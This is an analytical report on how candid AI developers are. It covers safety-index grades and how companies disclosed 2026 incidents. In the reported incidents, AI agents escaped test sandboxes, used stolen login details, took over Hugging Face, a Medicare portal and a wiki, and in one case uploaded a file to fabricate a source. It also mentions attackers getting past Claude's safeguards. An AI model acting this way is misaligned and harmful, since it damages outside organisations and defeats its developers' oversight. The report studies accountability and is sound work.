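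Seven experts from universities and nonprofits then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well. The Future of Life Institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to incident reporting and another to policy. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

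The institute also told reviewers what each grade means. In information sharing and public messaging, an A is for a company that provides "detailed, verifiable disclosures", cooperates fully with outside evaluations and argues for stronger safety standards. A C is for a company that shares "limited or curated" information and takes mixed or neutral positions on regulation. An F is for a company that "withholds or distorts safety information" and whose messaging undermines regulation or misleads the public.

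These descriptions combine openness with support for regulation. A company that published every test result but campaigned against new AI laws would fit none of them, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to grade its openness or its position on regulation.

### The grades and the reasons for them

The table compares the latest grades for information sharing with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral. The last column draws on the panel's comments and the evidence it received. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before the user types anything. A behaviour specification is a longer document describing how the company wants its models to act.

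| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Main points in the panel's comments and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | Publishes both system prompts and a behaviour specification; generally constructive on policy |
| OpenAI | B | B- | Publishes a specification; its position on legislation keeps shifting |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Hassabis's public messages differ from Google's political conduct |
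| Meta | D- | D+ | Weak record of disclosure, but a changed attitude to the risks of advanced AI |
| Z.ai | C- | D | More open than its Chinese peers; publishes neither prompts nor a specification |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | Publishes neither; rarely discusses extreme risk |
| xAI | C | D | Publishes some prompts; silent on most policy questions |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | Publishes neither; its chief executive rarely speaks in public |
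| Mistral | Not graded | D- | The most dismissive of the risks of advanced AI |

Six companies' grades fell and two rose. xAI fell three steps, from C to D, probably at least partly because it had stopped answering the survey, and answering is one of the domain's indicators. DeepSeek also fell three steps, but the reason is much less clear. The evidence given to reviewers describes its researchers and policy staff as engaging slightly more with extreme risk than before, and mentions no new failure to share information. Google DeepMind rose two steps even though the panel's published comments on its messaging are mostly critical.

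The panel had changed slightly, with Robert Trager of Oxford joining, and reviewers may have become stricter. A changed grade therefore doesn't prove that a company's behaviour changed.

The grades are also several months old. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence five days before OpenAI's June plan endorsing a possible slowdown and three months before Amodei accused the industry of having lied. In early December 2026, a year after the last winter edition, the institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects and did not mention a new one.

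### What the information-sharing grade measures

Only one of the domain's ten indicators directly concerns what companies and their leaders say in public about extreme risk. Seven of the others are close to yes-or-no questions, so their answers can be counted. In the table, companies get one point for each step they have taken, and xAI gets half a point for signing only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. "Seoul" refers to the voluntary commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

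| Company | Steps taken | Points out of 7 | Points without the institute's survey and statement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System prompts, specification, G7 report, EU code, Seoul, survey | 6 | 5 | B+ |
| OpenAI | Specification, G7 report, EU code, Seoul, survey | 5 | 4 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | G7 report, EU code, Seoul, survey | 4 | 3 | B- |
| Z.ai | Seoul, survey, superintelligence statement | 3 | 1 | D |
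| xAI | System prompts, part of EU code, Seoul | 2.5 | 2.5 | D |
| Meta | Seoul, survey | 2 | 1 | D+ |
| Mistral | EU code, Seoul | 2 | 2 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | 0 | 0 | D |
| DeepSeek | None | 0 | 0 | D- |

The institute has a stake in two of these indicators, its own survey and the superintelligence statement it organised. If both were removed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each lose one point and stay in the same order, but Z.ai would fall from fourth place to a tie with Meta, behind xAI and Mistral.

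The survey is arguably worth keeping, because companies do reveal things in it. OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law now obliges it to report some. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous capabilities before release. But a company gets credit for answering at all, so an evasive reply may count for as much as a frank one.

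The superintelligence statement is harder to justify as a measure of openness. A chief executive who believes his company can build superintelligence safely would be insincere if he signed a call to ban it. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed, but no corporate leader there has. The public can learn something about the leaders' policy preferences from this, but very little about what they know.

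System prompts and specifications at least let outsiders compare a company's instructions with its model's behaviour, and they can also reveal what the company has left unpublished. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, and the institute found that these were still missing in 2026. In 2025 somebody extracted a long document about Claude's character from one of the Claude models, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. xAI began publishing its prompts after unauthorised changes made Grok censor political material and then produce racially charged statements.

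None of these documents shows how dangerous a company believes its models are. A grade based only on extreme-risk statements and incident reporting would be a much closer measure of candour. Anthropic would probably still do well. xAI's grade would depend largely on whether reviewers credited the company with Musk's personal warnings. The current grade covers all ten indicators, so it also reflects how much a company cooperates with people who work on AI safety.

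### What the experts add

The reviewers considered more than the number of signatures. Mistral took two of the seven steps and Alibaba Cloud took none, but Mistral received the lower grade, most likely because its leaders have dismissed extreme risk. Meta received a better grade than Z.ai despite having fewer points, perhaps because reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude that a list of signatures would not show.

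Experts can also discount promises that companies haven't kept. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, agreeing to publish a safety framework, but neither has published one. When the panel graded frameworks, one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

The risk assessment domain, which covers the tests that companies run on their models, provides some of the most useful evidence about candour. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. Executives who say whether their latest model would help someone make a bioweapon therefore lack one of the most direct kinds of evidence.

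Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of its outside tests related to its own staff's use of the model. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing "only after some period of broad internal use". The panel then recommended that OpenAI assess a model's risks before its staff use it widely. Its rivals received no such recommendation, though some of them may do the same thing. Graders can hardly criticise practices they don't know about, but criticising only the disclosed ones gives companies a reason to stay silent about their weaknesses. OpenAI still received the joint highest grade for risk assessment, so any penalty for being frank was probably small.

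### Why the scores don't match the letters

The institute converts letter grades into numbers on a scale common in American universities. Anthropic's six domain grades are C+ (2.3), B- (2.7), B- (2.7), D+ (1.3), B (3.0) and B+ (3.3). They average 2.55, but the institute reports Anthropic's overall score as 2.66.

Rounding explains the difference. The institute averages the domain scores before turning them into letters, and it seems to round the letters down. If a domain score were 2.95, for example, the institute would print a B-, which a reader would convert back to 2.7. All nine reported scores are higher than the averages of the companies' letter grades, as one would expect if the institute always rounds down. With ordinary rounding, some would probably be lower.

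| Company | Average of its six letters | Reported score | Printed overall grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
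| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding down affects the headline results, though it is a legitimate choice and the institute describes its scale as one of "grade boundaries". The institute stressed that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. It also announced three failing grades, two of which would have been a D- under ordinary rounding.

The same rule makes it unclear how far apart the companies are in information sharing. Anthropic's B+ could represent a score from 3.3 to just under 3.7, and OpenAI's B- a score from 2.7 to just under 3.0. Anthropic's lead could be anywhere from about a third of a point to nearly a full point.

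### Contradictions in the published report

The report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table but C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the C, which fits the rounding rule. OpenAI's grade in the previous edition was C+, so the text may be out of date.

The institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety. This is true, but it suggests that at least one company reached a C-, when the highest grade in the table is a D+. Krishan (2026) repeated the statement in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*.

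An inconsistency about OpenAI's record on California's SB 53 matters more, because policy engagement counts towards the information-sharing grade. The evidence sheet lists "no public stance" on the bill, but according to the summary of the reviewers' comments, they criticised OpenAI for opposing it. The sheet also mentions a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor not to add state requirements to federal and international ones, which a reviewer could reasonably have read as opposition. Readers can't tell whether the sheet was incomplete or the reviewer overstated OpenAI's position.

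The institute also made smaller mistakes, which probably had little effect on the grades but suggest hurried editing. It says in one place that its survey has 35 questions and in another that it has 34. The published survey names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the models to answer about, though OpenAI and Anthropic answered about newer ones.

### How much a small difference means

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain, but if there were five, they would have given OpenAI 30 grades in all. Lowering one of those grades by a single step, such as from B to B-, would reduce the overall score by 0.01, so three such changes would explain the whole drop.

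Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud in the overall ranking is also 0.01, so their order means very little. xAI's score fell by 0.52, which would take about 50 one-step reductions spread over 30 grades, far too many to come from one or two harsh reviewers. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index rather than worse conduct by xAI, because the institute added two indicators to the current harms domain, on safety incidents and military use.

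For information sharing, suppose again that five reviewers' grades for a company typically differed from the average by about 0.7, or two steps. The average would then have a margin of error of roughly 0.3. The gap between Anthropic's B+ and OpenAI's B- would suggest a real difference but not prove one. The gap of more than a full point between the three leaders and Meta would be hard to explain by chance. The panel's division of the companies into three leaders and six others is therefore more trustworthy than the order within either group.

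### Objections and the institute's answers

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, so critics can ask whether it should grade the companies it wants regulated. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that the industry's race could end well only with "binding safety standards on everyone". Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering, called corporate self-governance inadequate on its own.

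The institute responds that it leaves the grading to independent experts without conflicts of interest, searches for evidence in the same way for every company, and publishes that evidence. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it invents grades to suit its campaigns. But its staff chose the reviewers and the indicators and wrote the description of each grade. They also placed their own verdict on each company before the quotations on extreme risk. For example, reviewers read that Altman had become "slightly more optimistic" before they read what he had said.

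Any resulting bias would tend to favour companies that warn of catastrophe and support regulation. That may have helped Anthropic, although the panel also sharply criticised it for weakening its promise to pause and for its military work. Mistral has more reason to complain, because the description of a D includes messaging that "downplays risks", and graders can't judge that without knowing how large the risks are. If Mensch sincerely thinks that others exaggerate them, he may be candid and still lose marks. But Mistral publishes no system prompts, behaviour specification or misuse reports, so it would probably have received a poor grade anyway.

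The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which makes it hard to see how much the experts disagreed. A company would average 3.0 if three reviewers each gave it a B, but also if they gave it an A, a B and a C. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It publishes some of their comments anonymously. Confidentiality may well help reviewers speak freely about companies they deal with, but the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

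A more basic problem is that the institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It records Anthropic's safety framework as substantially implemented, for instance, based on Anthropic's own survey answer. The institute calls this "a significant limitation", and it is especially serious for a measure of candour, because a company could improve its grade by publishing false reassurances. The institute tries to compensate by using investigative journalism and asking companies about their ties to outside testers. This will catch some false claims, but a company that lied about an internal test would probably get away with it unless an employee spoke up.

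The Chinese companies work under binding national rules, with penalties that can include fines of up to 5 per cent of turnover. They make fewer voluntary commitments than American companies, partly because their government expects different things of them. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this. Where it recorded that the companies had filed no G7 report, it also noted that they are not based in G7 countries.

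These steps made the comparison fairer, but evidence was still missing. On incident reporting, the institute gave reviewers the same description of Chinese law for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and nothing about what each company had reported, so reviewers couldn't use this material to tell the companies apart. The low grades are probably a fair description of how little the public learns from these companies, but they are much weaker evidence of how open the companies would be if they were free to choose.

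Tegmark and Nong warned Krishan against concluding from the ranking that American companies or closed models are safer. xAI, an American company with closed models, scored almost as badly as DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. Tegmark said the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on AI the longest, and he declined to guess which. Nine companies are too few for the grades to show which explanation is right.

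## How companies disclosed their own incidents in 2026

In the months after the panel's evidence closed, news emerged that several companies' AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests or training. No company had planned to announce such incidents, so how each handled the news provides evidence about its candour that a carefully prepared system card can't.

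The usual measure is disclosure lag, the time between when a company learns of an incident and when it tells the public. Companies often leave out the dates needed to calculate it. The table covers the main cases.

| Incident | When it happened | Company learned | Told the victim | Told a government | Told the public | Who made it public first | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
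| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Unknown | 21 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Statement, updates, conference talk, 37-page report |
| OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the victim was a government agency) | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | Press statements and a later account of its handling |
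| OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki | Spring | Unknown, but before the press report | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press | An explanation of its silence |
| OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, a library of shared software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By mid-September | Outsiders | An acknowledgement |
| Six cases of OpenAI models misbehaving | From October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August in at least five cases | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI | Six short reports |
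| Anthropic models got into three organisations | From April | After 21 July | By 30 July (two of the three) | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic | Statement; victims unnamed |
| A fourth Anthropic case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Anthropic | Unknown |
| Meta model left its test environment and got into outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Meta | A statement |
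| Google agents reached outside systems | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | The press | A confirmation |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a test environment | Unknown | Unknown | No victim | Unknown | No immediate comment | A security firm | Nothing at first |

None of these cases involves xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or noticed them without disclosing them.

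Moonshot, a competitor of DeepSeek, is the only Chinese company in the table. In The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, the American firm Frontier Security said that Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test environment built by the British government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) described a dispute over how the testers had set up the environment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* listed Moonshot among companies that had reported incidents, but Frontier Security reported this one. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3, so Moonshot may have had nothing to disclose until others reported the escape.

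### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems.

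Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted how OpenAI connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators had found stolen Hugging Face login details and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some while dealing with the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, 20 July, that its models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

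The first statement, from OpenAI (2026), was prompt and accepted that its models had carried out the attack. It named one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the other as more capable and unreleased. But the headline, which said that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation", gave little indication that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The statement also said that OpenAI ran its tests in "a highly isolated environment", without mentioning that agents had got out of it before.

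In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that it had missed warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal system, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of that system. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both led with the missed warnings.

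OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It added that the monitoring it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both admissions go against OpenAI's interest, because a lawyer for anyone the attack harmed could quote them.

OpenAI may have innocently left the warnings out of its July statement, since the report says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the warnings' significance earlier that month. That explanation is less convincing for the updates OpenAI added on 28 and 29 July, which also omitted the warnings. Fortune (2026) had already reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions.

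Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May, June and early July.

### The Medicare portal, day by day

The Australian case can be measured more exactly because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the timeline.

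During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company noticed the break-in during a review it had begun after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September.

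Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, but it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in eastern Australia, when it was still 9 September in California. Using either place's dates consistently gives 83 days. The extra day hardly matters here, but it would for a 72-hour legal deadline.

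The full delay before the public heard was 97 days, and it had three parts.

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not documented the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI investigates before telling the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The government checks the report and prepares to announce it | 10 to 24 September | 14 |
| Total | 19 June to 24 September | 97 |

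OpenAI could not disclose the break-in before detecting it, so the first 54 days mainly reflect a failure of detection, though the company may have found the break-in slightly before 12 August.

OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would waste officials' effort. But OpenAI had given Hugging Face its preliminary findings on the day it made the connection, so it knew how to warn a victim before finishing an investigation. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia sooner, according to Bot Mutiny.

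OpenAI made matters worse by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff read the message about 35 hours later. The email was fairly frank. In it, OpenAI told the agency that one of its models had run instructions on the server without a password, and offered evidence and a briefing. But OpenAI had better ways to reach the government, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier that month. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the matter.

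OpenAI was only partly to blame for the last 14 days. Services Australia took five days to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline, and nine to inform the prime minister's office. Its head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". A victim can want secrecy too, to finish repairs or to avoid embarrassment, and a company that goes public against the victim's wishes may do harm.

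### When the clock starts

A disclosure lag usually begins when the company learns of the incident. People affected by the incident may care more about the time since it happened, and measuring from that point changes the ranking.

| Case | From the event to the public | From discovery to the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 97 days | At least 43 days |
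| Anthropic's earliest case of the three | 91 to 120 days | At most 9 days |
| An OpenAI model's unauthorised upload | 320 to 350 days | 114 days |

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives only a month, April, for Anthropic's earliest incidents, so the table gives a range. Anthropic took longer to disclose its first incident after it happened than OpenAI had in the Medicare case, unless that incident fell in the last week of April. It was far quicker than OpenAI to disclose after discovery, since it started looking only after OpenAI's statement of 21 July and published its findings on 30 July.

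The last row shows an even longer delay for a less serious incident. During a test in October 2025, an OpenAI model uploaded a file to the internet so it would have a source to cite. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says that what appears to be the same case was discovered on 25 May, and OpenAI published it on 16 September. Nobody had to repair a system or warn a victim in the meantime. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often waited until it could report several cases together.

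How long OpenAI took to disclose the Hugging Face attack depends on the date of discovery, which can be disputed. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, one day after connecting its agents with it. The delay is 16 days if counted from 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal system, and 56 days if counted from 26 May, around when a team first noticed agents on the internet. Counting from 20 July is fair for the attack itself, which had not happened in May. But the public also had an interest in knowing that a leading developer's test environment had failed to contain its models, and OpenAI staff had seen evidence of that for weeks.

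Press reports can also use different end points when they count the days to disclosure. Tom's Hardware counted ten days from the attack until OpenAI told Hugging Face. OpenAI's own dates put the private warning nine days after the attack and the public statement ten days after it.

### Why the quickest company may not be the most candid

Measuring disclosure lag from the date of discovery favors companies that don't look for incidents. Suppose that Pellworth, the invented developer, finds a break-in after five days and announces it 30 days later. A rival that checks its records only once a year finds a similar break-in after 300 days and announces it five days later. The rival's disclosure lag is a sixth of Pellworth's, although its victim waited 305 days to hear, compared with 35 for Pellworth's. A fair comparison needs both the disclosure lag and the total time from break-in to announcement.

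Anthropic said it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Axios, two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Without the review, the public would probably never have heard of them. Anthropic deserves credit for the review, but it did it only because a rival's failure had shown what to look for, and by then some of the incidents were more than two months old.

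Hugging Face's announcement also makes OpenAI's quick disclosure less impressive. The attack was public and law enforcement knew about it before OpenAI said anything. Hugging Face had also found traces of an OpenAI system and of an outside account that OpenAI's agents had used, so it would probably have identified OpenAI soon. Even an insincere company would have confessed quickly under those circumstances. The Medicare incident is a better test of OpenAI's willingness to disclose, because the victim had noticed nothing, and OpenAI took about a month to tell it.

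The incidents also differed in severity. OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. In Australia, the agent reached summary statistics and internal file names, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the model's activity on three other government websites appeared entirely normal. A company could reasonably give a minor incident lower priority, but a simple case should also take less time to investigate.

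Shared contractors also make it harder to compare companies. All three of Anthropic's July cases involved test environments run by Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for other developers, including OpenAI. One mistake by such a contractor can cause incidents at several companies that look like separate failures. A contractor's involvement also makes incidents easier to disclose, because the developer can point to the supplier's environment. Irregular told Axios that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency", but it has a commercial interest in speaking well of a customer.

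### What the law required

Three sets of rules contain deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Two already applied in the summer of 2026.

| Rule | In force at the time? | Deadline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in immediate danger | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models; harm from a catastrophe; models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise the risk of one |
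| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same incidents as California's law |

Few of the year's incidents clearly met these definitions. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, so it would count only under the law's clause about deception. OpenAI's agents did get round the company's controls, but lawyers could argue over whether that was deception and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely. They could also argue over whether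 the law's exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour applies, since this test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the agents would escape.

The EU code fits the attack better because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. If it applied, OpenAI had to send an initial report by 25 July, five days after it learned that its models were involved. The Next Web pointed out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, also took part, so the company could not rely entirely on that argument. OpenAI made a public statement four days before the deadline, but it is unclear whether it also sent a report to the EU's AI Office.

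The Medicare break-in and Anthropic's three cases almost certainly did not meet California's definition, and probably did not meet Europe's. The deadlines are still a useful comparison for OpenAI's conduct in Australia. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the EU's five days on 17 August, and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia two weeks after the last of these dates.

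None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into, so a company could have met every deadline without informing Australia. Privacy laws often require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but there was no sign of a leak here. The Australian government is now considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

### OpenAI's deadlines for itself

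OpenAI set its own deadlines after Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI agents had taken over the German wiki. Company officials had known about the episode and decided not to disclose it, according to the Reuters story, which CNA published as *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* also quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosure.

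OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the timetable as six business days for cases that are ready to publish, 12 for those that need a little more work, and no fixed limit for complex ones.

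The framework's weak point is that it sets no deadline for the third category, which covers the most serious incidents, although it sets deadlines for lesser ones. The third category includes cases in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have belonged there, and the Medicare break-in presumably would have too. If OpenAI had instead applied its 12-day limit from 12 August, the public would have heard about the break-in by 28 August. A better rule would require a short preliminary notice within days and allow the full report to follow later, which is roughly what OpenAI did for Hugging Face.

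The framework still makes it harder for OpenAI to stay silent about incidents, because outsiders can hold the company to its published deadlines. Two days after the framework appeared, an employee in an Australian minister's office read about the deadlines and asked whether OpenAI was about to publish the Medicare case. OpenAI also said plainly that its first six reports were not complete and did not show the full range or severity of the incidents the framework covers.

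### Reports on customers' misuse

Some companies also report regularly on customers who misuse their models. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024, covering fraud, propaganda and hacking. Anthropic and Google publish their own. Meta's reports deal mainly with fake accounts on its social networks. xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies have no comparable series.

These reports contain useful facts, but they are less damaging to a company than an account of its own agents' behaviour, because the wrongdoer is somebody else and the company appears as the one that caught him. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for a largely automated spying campaign. The announcement was embarrassing because the spies had got past Claude's safeguards, but it also showed Anthropic's investigators at work and how capable Claude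 was. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, about two months before it told the public. The delay between discovery and disclosure was shorter for both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's July cases.

A company cannot see how people use its models once they have downloaded them to their own computers. This partly explains why DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no misuse reports, but all three also run services on which they could look for misuse. Even when a company does publish such reports, they cannot show how many offenders it failed to catch.

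### Does openness make a company look worse?

A company that reports its failures gives journalists more to write about. Suppose Pellworth has ten incidents in a year, detects nine and publishes all nine. A rival has 20, detects two and publishes one. Readers would count nine failures at Pellworth and one at the rival, even though the rival had twice as many incidents as Pellworth. If customers and politicians judge companies by that count, it makes commercial sense for companies to put less effort into detecting incidents and to publish fewer of those they find.

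Companies can reduce this unfairness by publishing how much they checked. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's later review covered "billions" of training and test runs, according to Information Age, but OpenAI has given no comparable total of incidents. The two companies' rates would not be directly comparable anyway, because Anthropic reviewed only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

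OpenAI looks bad mainly because outsiders kept finding things it had not disclosed, so the objection explains less of its bad press than it might seem to. Hugging Face, the Australian prime minister, Reuters and other outsiders were the first to publicise the four cases in the table in which OpenAI's agents got into or took over something that belonged to others. The six reports that OpenAI volunteered in September mostly concern smaller matters.

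The objection applies better to Anthropic's July statement, which revealed three break-ins that might have stayed secret. Counting incidents alone would punish the company for disclosing them. Still, the statement was less damaging to Anthropic than it would have been a month earlier, because OpenAI's larger attack had already drawn most of the criticism. A count would treat Google lightly, since its case adds only one incident to the company's total, even though Google confirmed it about four months after the events, once the press had the story.

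## Whether lobbying, pledges and investor filings match public warnings

A company's lobbying, pledges and investor filings are a useful check on what its leaders say in public. Executives usually risk little by warning of catastrophe in an interview, but a company risks more when it takes a side on a bill, keeps a promise that its rivals have not made, or tells investors, who can sue it, about the dangers of its products.

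### Positions on state and federal laws

The table covers four state bills and one federal proposal. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have made developers of the most powerful models follow safety protocols, overseen by a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the law firm O'Melveny, describes SB 53 as the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies. Federal pre-emption means a national law that would override the states' own AI laws.

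Most of the entries come from the Future of Life Institute. "Trade group" means that only an industry association took the position, and that the company is a member or affiliate of that association.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025, though it prefers federal rules |
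| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for another way to comply in 2025; supported the law in 2026 | None recorded | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Wanted federal leadership and warned about state rules |
| Meta | Opposed | None recorded | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Musk personally supported it | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |
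| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

Anthropic's positions fit its warnings best, although those positions have shifted. In 2025 Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set safety standards. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later that year, it said that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level", as OpenAI also argues. But Anthropic said AI was developing too fast for California to wait for federal action, whereas OpenAI wanted California to accept companies' voluntary agreements with federal agencies in place of its own requirements.

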